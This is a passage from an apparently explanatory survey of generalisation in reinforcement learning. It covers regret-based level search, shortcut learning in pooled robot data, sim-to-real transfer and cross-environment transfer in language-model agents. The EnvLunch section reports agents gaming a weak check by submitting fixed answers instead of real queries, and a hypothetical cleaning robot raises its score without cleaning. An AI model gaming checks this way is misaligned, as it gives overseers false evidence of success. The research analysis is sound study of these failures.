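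Longer training was a poor substitute for the search. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy goal after the usual 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most of the search methods achieved in 200 million. The search adds computing time because the agent has to play levels it doesn't train on. In the cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

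When the share of distinguishing levels was below a certain threshold, most versions of the search found too few of them to change the agent's behaviour. Maps of one agent's performance by cheese position also showed that the mouse still failed to get the cheese in some places.

### Estimating regret

The worst results came from errors in the regret estimates. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return in a level, which a developer seldom knows. In these experiments, regret was instead estimated as the highest return any attempt had achieved in the level minus the current agent's average return.

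Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level, but has never opened more than one and now opens one every time. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2 but its estimated regret is 0, so the search discards a level the agent still needs to train on. This probably explains why ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests, where agents seldom earn a high return by chance when chests are scarce. When a separate program computed the best possible return for each level, ACCEL handled every non-zero share of distinguishing levels in all three games.

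Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this matters more as environments grow. Their new estimate did better in their experiments, especially in large environments when combined with a generator that gets more frequent feedback.

Another option is to select levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does this, favouring levels that the agent solves on some attempts but not on others. This doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it could be a poor way to find shortcuts. If a mouse always runs to the corner and never gets cheese placed elsewhere, the mazes with cheese elsewhere are the most informative, but they have zero learnability,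 just like mazes it can't solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralisation.

A store of high-regret levels can also fill up with near-duplicates. To avoid this, Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, compared levels by the states the agent visits and the actions it takes in them, and favoured levels that differed from those already in the store. In their tests, selecting for diversity alone worked better than selecting for regret alone, and combining the two worked best. They measured general performance in new levels and did not test whether agents had learned proxy goals.

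### What the search takes for granted

The developer needs to be able to produce scenes that expose the proxy goal, but doesn't need to know what that goal is. When the original training levels included no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could not find any if its edits were unable to move the cheese out of the corner. When the edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation from the same starting point. What the generator and the edits can change therefore matters more than how often distinguishing levels happen to appear.

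The reward must also be correct in the scenes the search finds, which is a strong assumption because those scenes are unusual and developers may never have checked the reward in them. For example, a cleaning robot's reward might come from a camera that covers only part of the floor. A search for high regret will train the robot most in the rooms where its reward is furthest below the maximum. If the camera misses most of the dirt in those rooms, the extra training improves the robot's score without making the rooms cleaner.

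### When the search drifts away from the task

Searching can also move training away from the scenes the agent will meet. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the training data in reinforcement learning already change as the policy changes, and that adaptive environment design adds a second source of change. Garcin and colleagues measured one cost of this with a quantity they call the shift gap:

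ShiftGap(π) = (average return on training levels, weighted by how often the method selects them) − (average return on the same levels, weighted equally).

A large positive value means the agent does well on the levels it practises most but worse on the training set as a whole.

In one study, agents trained mostly on the Procgen levels where their predictions of their own return were least accurate. This changes how often each level appears without generating new ones. Across the 16 games, it raised scores on new levels by an average of 30% compared with drawing levels uniformly, but scores on new levels did not improve in three games, including Miner. In Miner, the average score on the 200 training levels fell from 12.6 to 11.3, although the agent did as well as before on the levels it practised most. Adding more training levels narrowed the generalisation gap only because it lowered the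 training score, and the shift gap was about as large as the loss in training score.

Generating new levels caused more problems. Garcin and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent sees only nearby tiles and must find a hidden goal. In the target levels, green moss tiles tend to lie near the goal and orange lava tiles away from it, so a good agent explores mossy areas first. The level generator could also produce layouts where these patterns were absent or reversed. Agents trained with ACCEL and similar methods scored poorly on both the original training levels and new target levels, so their generalisation gap was small.

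The remedy, data-regularised environment design (DRED), keeps generated levels close to a sample of real ones:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on 512 target levels. This is a network that compresses each level into a short code and learns to rebuild the level from it.
2. Choose pairs of real levels, blend their codes and turn the results into new levels.
3. Run the agent on the new levels. Keep those that it solves at least once and whose scores are high enough to earn a place in the store.
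4. Begin training on the real levels alone, then gradually bring in the generated ones.

On 2,048 held-out target levels, DRED's returns were 1.2 times those of the next best method. On mazes with nine times the area, it solved three times as many. Introducing the generated levels gradually was important. ACCEL still drifted when it started with the 512 real levels, but a version that gradually introduced levels made with the same kind of edits outperformed every method except DRED. All of this evidence on generated levels comes from one gridworld.

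The moss tiles and the cheese in the corner are both regularities in the training levels that an agent can exploit. Following moss is sensible because the pattern continues in the target levels, while going to the corner is a mistake because the cheese will move. A search program cannot distinguish the regularities that will last from those that won't. If the generator can place moss anywhere, minimax-regret training will also optimize the agent for levels where moss is misleading, and an agent that sees only nearby tiles can't do well both in those levels and in levels where moss is a reliable guide.

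DRED has the opposite weakness. If the cheese lay in the corner in all 512 sample levels, the autoencoder would probably keep it there, so the shortcut would still work. Developers therefore have to decide which regularities they expect in deployment. They can build those into the generator and let everything else vary.

### Shortcuts in pooled robot data

A robot policy learns from recorded demonstrations, so its developers often can't generate new scenes at will. They pool recordings from many laboratories instead, which can create shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its component datasets. All three consistently picked up a coke can instead, a task found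 only in another component.

The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each laboratory tends to record a few tasks in a few places from fixed cameras. Each component dataset therefore has little variety but looks very different from the others. As a result, a policy can identify the laboratory from the background and predict the likely task without using the instruction.

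*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows why training may not correct this. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the policy has seen the image, satisfies

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If a scene comes with one instruction in 99% of recordings and another in 1%, H is about 0.08 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction then predicts the recorded actions almost as well as one that reads it. As with the rare distinguishing mazes, the exceptions are too few to make the shortcut costly.

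Instructions can make little difference to a model's success. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise found that existing policies kept much of their performance when the experimenters removed the instructions. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), policies built on different pretrained vision-language models varied substantially in how prone they were to shortcuts, even after training on the same data.

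Xing and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model of two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera views. If task and view are independent within each dataset, the normalised mutual information between them in the pooled data is

4 / (D + 4).

This measure is 0 when the view carries no information about the task and 1 when each determines the other. D is the sum of the task entropy and the view entropy over both datasets. With one task and one view per dataset, D is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views per dataset, D is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

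The improvement is smaller than it looks because the view still identifies a recording's dataset, which is exactly one bit of information. More variety within each dataset only makes that bit a smaller part of what the policy has to learn. Sharing tasks or views between the datasets reduces the information itself, and giving both datasets the same mix of tasks and views removes it.

To test this, Xing and colleagues trained policies in a simulator on two datasets, each with its own range of camera views and object positions. They then tested the policies with those pairings swapped. More variety within each dataset and smaller differences between the datasets both reduced the use of shortcuts. The main exception was that more varied object positions did not help a policy that received no instructions.

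More variety can also backfire. In another test, the number of camera views rose from two to ten, but each task had its own view, so the view alone identified the task. One model's success rate fell to zero when the pairings of task and view were swapped.

They also tried a fix on a real robot arm with two cameras. The original recordings showed one object from one camera and a second object from the other. The team fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy, on these recordings, then asked it for each object using the camera that had not recorded that object. The table shows how often the robot succeeded and how people scored its tendency to do the wrong task.

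| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from one camera | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object recorded from both cameras | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With generated images showing each recording from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked even though the robot still had no recordings of the first two objects from the opposite cameras. Each camera view now came with two possible instructions, so a policy that used the view to choose the task would often be wrong in training. If half of the recordings show the third object, the information the camera view provides about the task falls from 1 bit to 0.5 bits. Laboratories that pool data can do the same by agreeing on a few tasks that they all record.

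Generating the missing views needs no new demonstrations, so it suits existing collections. It was less effective here, and Xing and colleagues did not test it on a collection the size of Open X-Embodiment, where image errors and the amount of computation could become problems. Their experiments also don't identify which cues policies rely on when trained on the whole collection.

### Altered copies of a database

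In some tasks, a developer can expose a shortcut by changing the scene after the agent has given its solution. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvLunch*, use this to train language-model agents on databases without any human-written questions. A task in EnvLunch works as follows:

1. A program combines random but valid database operations into a query and runs it.
2. The agent sees the database and the result, but not the query.
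3. The agent explores the database and submits a query of its own that should produce the same result.
4. The program runs both queries on altered copies of the database that the agent has never seen, and rewards the agent if the results agree.

The altered copies of the database keep an agent from passing with a fixed answer. Suppose the hidden query counts the orders from Leeds and returns 40. An agent could submit a query that just prints 40, which would be correct on the original database. But each copy lacks 30% of the rows in every table with at least 20 rows. If one copy has 27 orders from Leeds, a real count returns 27 and the fixed answer fails. For tasks that use Python instead of SQL, the program also rescales columns of measurements.

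The reward for a submitted query is

R = (1 + 0.5 · (1 − t/t_max)) · min over copies of m.

m is the agreement between the two results in a copy, from 0 to 1, t is the number of turns the agent used, and t_max is the turn limit. Because of the minimum, a query must work in every copy to earn full marks. The program also discards any task whose result is the same in all the copies, because a fixed answer would pass it.

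Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the copies on 208 held-out tasks of this kind. The untrained model scored 28.1. Training with the copies raised the score to 46.1, while training without them lowered it to 16.8. Without the copies, the check was easy to exploit, and the agent stopped querying the database and submitted a fixed answer as every query.

The training also helped with ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues used it as a warm-up for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, then trained them further on six data-analysis benchmarks. Averaged over different amounts of further training, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher than without the warm-up for the smaller model and 9.3 points higher for the larger one. None of the test databases appeared in the warm-up. When the models instead practised on questions they had written about the same databases, the smaller model gained 5.2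 to 6.4 points, while the larger model's results ranged from a 4.0-point loss to a 1.6-point gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the self-written questions gave a less reliable signal because nothing checked their answers.

On seven other benchmarks, including household tasks and app use, the average gains were smaller, at 3.7 and 5.5 points. The smaller model gained almost nothing on apps and did very slightly worse on spreadsheets.

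Altered copies of a database expose a shortcut only if the alterations make it fail. Suppose that all orders from Leeds, and no others, have shop code 7. A query meant to count Leeds orders could count orders with code 7 instead and give the right answer. Deleting rows doesn't change that, because the remaining orders with code 7 are still exactly the ones from Leeds. To expose the mistake, a copy would need a Leeds order with a different code or an order from another city with code 7.

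## Carrying policies from simulation to real robots

Robot policies trained in simulation can learn shortcuts specific to the simulator. However many rooms a simulator generates, they all share the same rendering method, approximation of physics and assumptions about how fast motors respond. A policy that relies on any of these may fail on a real robot.

### Where a simulator differs from a robot

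Simulated images tend to be too clean. Real cameras add blur and noise, and real surfaces reflect light in ways that take a lot of computation to reproduce. The simulated physics is also approximate, because developers have to guess most of the masses, friction coefficients and joint stiffnesses. A simulator can also pause while the network computes its next action, but a real robot and the objects around it keep moving.

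These errors can be large. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) compared a real two-armed robot with a simulated copy that used the default settings. When both followed the same commands, the simulated grippers were on average 83 mm from the positions of the real ones.

Developers can measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match it, or vary the simulator so widely that the real world resembles another simulated variant. Most projects do some of both.

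### Measuring the robot

Fitting a simulator to measurements is called system identification. Baik and Lee's version works as follows:

1. Send the real robot several sequences of commands and record where its grippers and joints go.
2. Draw thousands of candidate settings for the simulated robot's physics.
3. Replay the same commands under each candidate. Running 4,096 simulations in parallel cuts this from hours to minutes.
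4. Give each candidate the score J = e_p/0.03 + e_r/0.2 + e_j/0.0025. Here e_p is the largest error in gripper position, in metres, e_r is the largest error in gripper rotation, in radians, and e_j is the mean squared error of the joint angles.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest J, but accept it only if each error is below the number that divides it.

On ten recorded movements not used in the fitting, the average error fell from 83 mm to 13 mm. The largest error in each movement averaged 41 mm, down from 121 mm. That is still above the 30 mm limit in step 5, which applied only to the calibration movements, so the match between simulator and robot did not fully carry over to new movements.

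Measurement can also show that a simulator has the wrong structure. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the cube's faces with a five-fingered hand, while existing software chose which faces to turn. In the team's earlier model of the hand, the two outer joints of each finger moved about equally far with each action. In the real hand, as in a human one, the segment nearer the palm bends first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this and then fitted the model to recordings, which improved performance significantly. Randomly varying friction in the old model would probably not have helped, since no friction value would make the joints bend in sequence.

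### Randomising the simulator

Measurement cannot settle everything in advance, because the next mug may be heavier and the next kitchen darker. Domain randomisation covers such differences during training:

1. List the quantities that are uncertain or will change, such as lighting, camera position, mass and friction.
2. Choose a range for each one, around the measured value if there is one.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every quantity and build the scene. The values stay fixed until the episode ends.
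4. Let the policy practise in the scene, or let a scripted expert perform the task there and record it for the policy to imitate.
5. Repeat over many episodes, so that the policy learns to do well on average across the ranges.
6. Freeze the network and run it on the real robot.

Baik and Lee sampled object masses from 0.1 to 0.5 kg and static friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6. They tilted the cameras by up to 5°, varied the brightness from about a third to almost three times its normal level, and used 80 mug shapes. They did not test the ranges separately, so their results don't show which ones mattered.

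A camera image does not reveal an object's mass or friction, but a policy with memory can infer them from how the object moves. In an invented example, a robot pushes a block across a table with a force of 1 newton, and the block accelerates at 1 m/s². With a force of 2 newtons it accelerates at 6 m/s². For a sliding block,

acceleration = force/m − μg,

where m is the mass, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². The extra newton added 5 m/s², so the mass is 1/5 = 0.2 kg. Friction must account for the missing 4 m/s² in each push, so μ is about 0.41. A neural network doesn't have to solve these equations explicitly. It only has to learn that after seeing such movements, a certain force works best.

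The policy for OpenAI's robot hand had a recurrent memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that it adapted in this way during a trial, although its weights were frozen. They attribute this to training with automatic domain randomisation, their method for steadily widening the range of simulated conditions and making the simulations harder.

Ranges that are too wide can make a policy overcautious. Suppose a robot carries a mug on a flat tray. The mug slides if the tray accelerates faster than μg, so the quickest safe way to move it 1 metre, from rest to rest, takes 2/√(μg) seconds. If the real friction coefficient μ is 0.4, that is 1.0 seconds. A policy that has no memory and must never let the mug slide has to assume the lowest friction in its training range. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, it takes 1.4 seconds. If a developer extends the range down to 0.05 to be safe, it takes 2.9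 seconds with every mug, even those with more grip. A policy with memory can start gently and speed up if the mug stays put, but the gentle start still takes time. Measurement is therefore still useful with randomisation, because it lets the developer choose narrower ranges.

### MolmoBot

OpenAI's robot hand always handled the same kind of object inside a purpose-built cage. *MolmoB0T* (Deshpande, Guru and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether simulation alone could prepare a robot for unfamiliar objects in ordinary rooms.

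Their scenes came from MolmoSpaces, where Korniak and colleagues also trained their robots. For *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 230,000 indoor scenes, including houses from ProcTHOR and about 110,000 scenes that a language model helped to design, such as museums and cat cafés. They also supplied 42 million tested grasps for 48,000 objects. To make the scenes usable, they let the objects settle under simulated gravity, then removed any objects that kept jittering or were stuck inside others.

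No person recorded the demonstrations for MolmoBot. A scripted planner, which knows the exact position of everything in the simulator, produced them:

1. It places objects in a scene and randomises the lighting, textures, friction and cameras.
2. It looks up possible grasps for the target and discards those that would hit something or that the arm cannot reach.
3. It approaches, grasps, lifts and places the object, with small random errors added to the movements.
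4. If it drops the object, it starts again. The program discards the episode after more than three retries.

The recorded retries show the policy how to recover from a mistake. The full dataset has 1.7 million demonstrations, or 5,704 hours of robot activity, in about 94,000 of the available scenes. Generating it took about 6,500 hours of graphics-processor time. Deshpande and colleagues estimate that each demonstration cost 1 to 2 cents, which puts the total at $17,000 to $34,000.

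MolmoBot was trained without real robot data, but it builds on Molmo2, a model pretrained on real images, video and text. Deshpande and colleagues froze the part that processes images so that it would not adapt to the look of the simulator.

The policy was tested on a real arm in four rooms at two institutions, with ten pick-and-place tasks per room and three attempts at each. The comparison policies, π0 and π0.5, were trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, including DROID, which uses the same type of arm. The table gives success rates in per cent.

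| Policy | Robot data | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 90 | 70 | 87 | 70 | 79.2 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 60 | 53 | 23 | 50 | 46.7 |
| π0.5 | Real | 27 | 63 | 10 | 57 | 39.2 |
| π0 | Real | 3 | 20 | 0 | 13 | 9.2 |

MolmoBot leads π0.5 by 40 points overall, far more than chance would explain, but the lead varies greatly between rooms. In the kitchen it is 7 points, with a standard error of about 12. The kitchen camera looked over the robot's shoulder, as most DROID cameras do, while MolmoBot had trained with cameras placed all around the workspace. So part of MolmoBot's advantage in the other rooms probably comes from coping with unfamiliar camera positions. Camera position can't be the whole explanation, since π0.5 also did fairly well in the office.

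### Data or model design?

MolmoBot differs from π0.5 in both its training data and its network. To separate the effects of the two, Deshpande and colleagues trained MolmoBot-Pi0, which has the same architecture as π0 but learned only from their simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials, compared with 9.2% for π0, so changing the data raised the success rate by 37.5 percentage points.

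Model design mattered too. A version of MolmoBot that sees only the current images succeeded in 72.5% of trials, 26 points more than MolmoBot-Pi0, which was trained on the same simulated data for the same number of steps. MolmoBot-Pi0, which uses the older architecture, scored only 7.5 points above π0.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 37.5 points also don't measure the general value of simulated data against real data. Most of the simulated demonstrations for this arm showed it picking up and placing objects, which is what the test required. The data for π0 covered a wider range of tasks. A real dataset with the same focus and variety of cameras as the simulated data might have closed much of the gap.

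In further experiments, Deshpande and colleagues trained policies only to pick things up, and changed one property of the data at a time:

- **Demonstrations:** going from 10,000 to 50,000, with the scenes and types of object held fixed, improved results both in simulation and on the real robot.
- **Types of object:** going from 10 to 100, with 50,000 demonstrations in total, helped in simulation, but the benefit on the real robot soon levelled off.
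- **Scenes:** using more of them, again with 50,000 demonstrations, made little difference in either test.

The last result seems to conflict with the real-robot power laws, in which adding places steadily reduced the error. But each simulated house has several rooms, so even the smallest training set contained many backgrounds, and the gains from variety may already have levelled off. The real tests, with 30 attempts per policy in a single room, were also too small to detect modest effects. The finding agrees with Korniak and colleagues' result that varied objects help more than varied scenes for picking things up.

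MolmoBot did much worse with doors. Deshpande and colleagues trained a separate policy for a wheeled, two-armed robot and tried it three times on each of three real doors. The robot grasped the handle in four of the nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults occurred in five trials, including both successful ones, so the policy might have done better on a more reliable robot. But the four trials without hardware faults all failed because of the policy. In two the base hit something, in one the arm reached a joint limit, and in one the robot failed to grasp the handle.

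All but one of the successful grasps were on the same door. The other two doors had their handles on the right, which was rare in the training data even though it had about 15,000 scenes.

### Varying the simulated objects

In *RFW-A*, Lyu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained every policy on 500 simulated demonstrations and varied only how many versions of the simulated object they used. Their five tasks included closing a pair of doors and pressing down a toaster lever. For each task, they found a simulated object similar to the real one and edited its dimensions and joints to make more versions. Each policy then had ten attempts on the real object. Policies trained with one version succeeded in an average of 6.2 attempts, compared with 7.2 for five versions and 8.0 for ten.

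The edits also made the simulated object more like the real one, so the gain may come from this closer match as well as from variety. Each policy was tested only on the object it had been prepared for, so the experiment measures transfer from simulation to reality but not to unfamiliar objects.

*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested training with more simulated objects and more demonstrations. A group of AI agents searches the internet for pictures of a type of object, such as mugs, and writes a program that generates mugs with the same range of shapes. Another agent adapts a single human demonstration to each new shape. As the number of simulated objects per task grew from 10 to 160, and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 16,000, the average score on unfamiliar real objects rose from 57.6% to more than 96%. Because objects and demonstrations increased together, these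 results don't show how much each contributed.

Dai and colleagues also found that varied objects help only if they are realistic. The language model GPT-6-Astra generated objects one at a time. These were more varied by a standard measure, but some had misshapen bodies or handles. Policies trained on the agents' more plausible objects scored 41.5 points higher on average.

The demonstrations have to be realistic as well. GPT-6-Astra wrote programs that solved more than 95% of the simulated tasks, yet policies that imitated these programs failed almost entirely on the real robot. The programs paused at odd moments and often moved the gripper to where its camera couldn't see the target. They could still succeed because they knew every object's position, but the policies depended on cameras.

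### Collecting real data in many homes

Developers can avoid the gap between simulation and reality by collecting demonstrations in many real homes. Physical Intelligence did this for its π0.5 model. It reported in 2025 that the model performed better in new homes as the number of training homes grew, and that with about 100 training homes it performed almost as well as a model trained on data from the test homes.

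This breadth can be lost when a developer adapts the model to a new robot. Baik and Lee fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 real demonstrations per task, all from one mock kitchen. The robot completed 67.8% of the steps in its tasks in that kitchen, 21.3% in a pantry, and 29% in a real home. Increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 200 helped little once the furniture or lighting changed. Lin and colleagues similarly found that extra demonstrations in the same places helped little.

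SimVLA, Baik and Lee's own policy, has the same kind of architecture as π0.5 but learned to control the robot entirely in simulation. Its training included about 200,000 scripted demonstrations of 35 kitchen tasks, a million automatically generated questions about where things were in the simulated scenes, and 22,000 recordings of the policy's own attempts in other simulators. In the mock kitchen it completed 54.4% of the steps, fewer than π0.5 with 200 demonstrations but more than π0.5 with 50. Unlike π0.5, it did about as well in the pantry and the home as in the mock kitchen.

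These figures measure progress, so a robot that finds and grasps a mug but misses the sink still gets partial credit. They are not comparable with MolmoBot's success rates. The home tests covered only two tasks, with ten attempts at each.

Collecting real data requires people, robots and access to homes, and each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time. DROID contains 350 hours from 564 real scenes, while MolmoBot's simulated data contains 5,704 hours from 94,000 scenes. Once a simulation works, developers can also regenerate the data for another robot, as Baik and Lee did for three. But they first have to build the objects, the planner and a good model of the robot, and they can only teach what they can simulate. MolmoBot and SimVLA handle rigid objects and things with hinges or drawers. Folding laundry would be much harder to simulate, but a person can demonstrate it by remote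 control. Policies trained on pooled real recordings can also learn shortcuts.

Combining the routes can work better than either alone. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on a large amount of simulated data and a small amount of real data to put away a marker pen. Its success rate on the real robot rose from 60% to 92%.

None of these comparisons includes π0.7, a successor to π0.5 that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, so they don't show which approach works best now.

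### Predicting real performance from simulated tests

Real trials are slow, so a simulated test that predicted their results would save a great deal of work. Researchers check this by running several policies in both settings and comparing the scores. They usually report two numbers:

- **Pearson correlation** is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no such relationship.
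- **Mean maximum rank violation** measures the cost of ranking policies wrongly. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference from any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages over the policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and the simulator swaps the last two, the result is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for tests in MolmoSpaces. Ranawaka and colleagues built their simulated scenes from videos of the real ones, and found an average correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018 over seven tasks. For the same policies, the correlation in another simulator, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower, so developers can't assume that a realistic-looking simulator will predict real performance well.

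These correlations are based on few policies. Ranawaka and colleagues compared five policies on each of four easier tasks and three on each of three harder ones. With five policies, a correlation of 0.91 on one task has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.99. The average over all seven tasks is much stronger evidence than the correlation on any one task.

A high correlation between simulated and real scores can also hide a bias towards policies trained in simulation. Deshpande and colleagues report simulated picking scores and real pick-and-place scores for six policies, which give a correlation of 0.93. In simulation, MolmoBot-Pi0 scored 66% and π0.5 scored 18%, but on the real robot they scored 47% and 39%. The simulated test ranked the two correctly but exaggerated the difference about sixfold, probably because only MolmoBot-Pi0 had been trained on simulated images and physics.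 Simulated tests are more reliable for comparing policies with similar training.

Even if a simulator ranks policies correctly, a developer cannot infer from the ranking how often a real robot will succeed. The policy that opened two real doors in nine trials had opened 78% of simulated ones. Before relying on a simulated score, a developer needs real trials of at least a few policies on the same task, including some that scored poorly in simulation.

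## Transfer in agents built on language models

A language model can distinguish a running shoe from a sandal before it has ever used a shopping website, because it was pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A CoinRun network, by contrast, starts from random weights and has to learn even to recognize an obstacle. Because a language model learns so much in pretraining, its most recent training may contribute little to its success in an unfamiliar environment.

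Developers usually turn such a model into an agent in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded solutions, much as in behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task itself and typically receives a reward only if it succeeds.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a new skill, make it use an existing skill more reliably, or damage a skill that the training tasks don't need. A study can tell these apart only if it tests the model in every test environment both before and after training. Without the earlier test, a score of 30% could be a gain from 20% or a loss from 40%.

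Giving the starting model many attempts helps show whether training taught a new skill or improved an existing one. Suppose a model completes a task in 5% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. In 64 attempts, the starting model would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. It could already do the task, and training made it succeed more often. If the starting model fails in thousands of attempts, even with worked examples in its prompt, training probably taught it something new. This check is less useful for tasks that an agent can complete by guessing.

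Researchers can also compare an agent's behaviour before and after training. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, did this for agents that use a computer's command line. They propose that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning supply skills, such as installing a package or running a test suite, while reinforcement learning mainly shapes behaviours that span several steps, such as checking a result before declaring the task finished.

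Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark which of 60 skills appeared in an agent's work on 589 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare. Skills that tended to appear together still did so, with a correlation of 0.83 between the records from before and after training. But tasks that had called on similar skills before training often no longer did, with a correlation of only 0.27. They conclude that training reorganised the use of existing skills more than it added new ones.

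The contrast between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. Each comparison of two skills uses 589 tasks, but each comparison of two tasks uses only 60 skills, so chance differences between attempts add much more noise to the task comparisons. Running the starting agent twice on every task would show how low the correlation falls without training. The records also show only whether a skill appeared, so they would not reveal whether an agent had learned to use the same skills better.

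Yao and colleagues also tried to predict from the records whether the agent had solved a task. A classifier that used 12 behaviours ranked a solved task above an unsolved one 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for one that used skills and 50% for guessing. But behaviour can be a result of success or failure as well as a cause, since an agent that is stuck tends to repeat itself. They therefore adjusted the reward to change two behaviours. A bonus for checking results before finishing made the agent check more often but did not raise its scores. A penalty for repeating nearly identical commands reduced repetition and raised its scores.

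### Losses after training in one environment

In their January 2026 study of the "generalization tax", Liu and colleagues trained a model in one text environment at a time and tested it in three others. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a customer's request. ALFWorld contains household tasks, and ScienceWorld contains laboratory experiments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck.

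Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld at first, so its performance there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting points. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and on unfiltered recordings of the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

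The table shows success rates in per cent for the fine-tuned starting point, averaged over three runs. Bold marks the agent's training environment.

| Reinforcement learning in | WebShop | ALFWorld | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 21.9 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| WebShop | **67.0** | 17.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 30.5 | **82.5** | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Sokoban | 34.0 | 20.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
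| ScienceWorld | 35.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every agent improved in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. The average drop in those three was 6.7 points after training in ALFWorld, 4.7 after WebShop, 3.7 after Sokoban and 2.2 after ScienceWorld.

Liu and colleagues found that the amount of information in each observation and the amount of planning a task needs fitted this order better than the realism of the training environment did. ALFWorld resembles ScienceWorld far more than Sokoban does, yet the agent trained on Sokoban did better in ScienceWorld than the one trained on ALFWorld. Observations averaged about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and WebShop, 2,900 in ScienceWorld and 1,600 in ALFWorld. Attempts averaged 44.0 steps in Sokoban, 43.5 in ScienceWorld, 42.0 in ALFWorld and 33.9 in WebShop.

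Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative. The measure of planning is also doubtful, because every failed attempt counts as 50 steps. At a success rate of 14.1%, failures alone would contribute about 43 of Sokoban's 44 steps. The figure therefore depends mostly on how often the model fails and is a poor measure of how long a good plan has to be.

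A simpler explanation for the order may be that the agents that learned most also forgot most. The ALFWorld agent gained 60.6 points in its own environment, and the ScienceWorld agent only 20.2. To check this, Liu and colleagues doubled the length of training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there above ALFWorld's. The Sokoban agent then scored 36.9 in WebShop, still well above the ALFWorld agent's 30.5. In ScienceWorld, however, it had dropped to 9.7, about the same as the ALFWorld agent. The size of the gain may therefore explain part of the loss, but it doesn't explain everything.

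### Irrelevant details, earlier fine-tuning and written reasoning

Researchers can test the effect of rich observations directly by adding information without changing the task. Liu and colleagues inserted text unrelated to the goal, such as a remark that the wall is blue, into half of the training episodes, so the agent had to pick out the relevant parts of what it read.

Across both starting points, the added text raised the score in 11 of 15 tests in other environments, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The average gain was 2.8 points. The fine-tuned model that trained in WebShop benefited most clearly. It scored 21.9 on ALFWorld before training, 17.0 after training without the added text and 25.8 after training with it. Too much added text makes the training task hard to learn, so Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the amount until training performance starts to drop.

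The choice of text can make a better score weaker evidence of transfer. One suggestion for ALFWorld is a monitor that shows a random page from WebShop. An agent trained with such pages has already seen part of WebShop, so WebShop is no longer an entirely new environment for testing it.

The supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also helped the model keep its performance in the environments it covered. After subsequent training in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell only from 38.3 to 34.0, whereas from the other starting point it fell from 34.4 to 15.0. The recordings from WebShop and ALFWorld included failed attempts, so just seeing how an environment works may help a model retain what it can do there.

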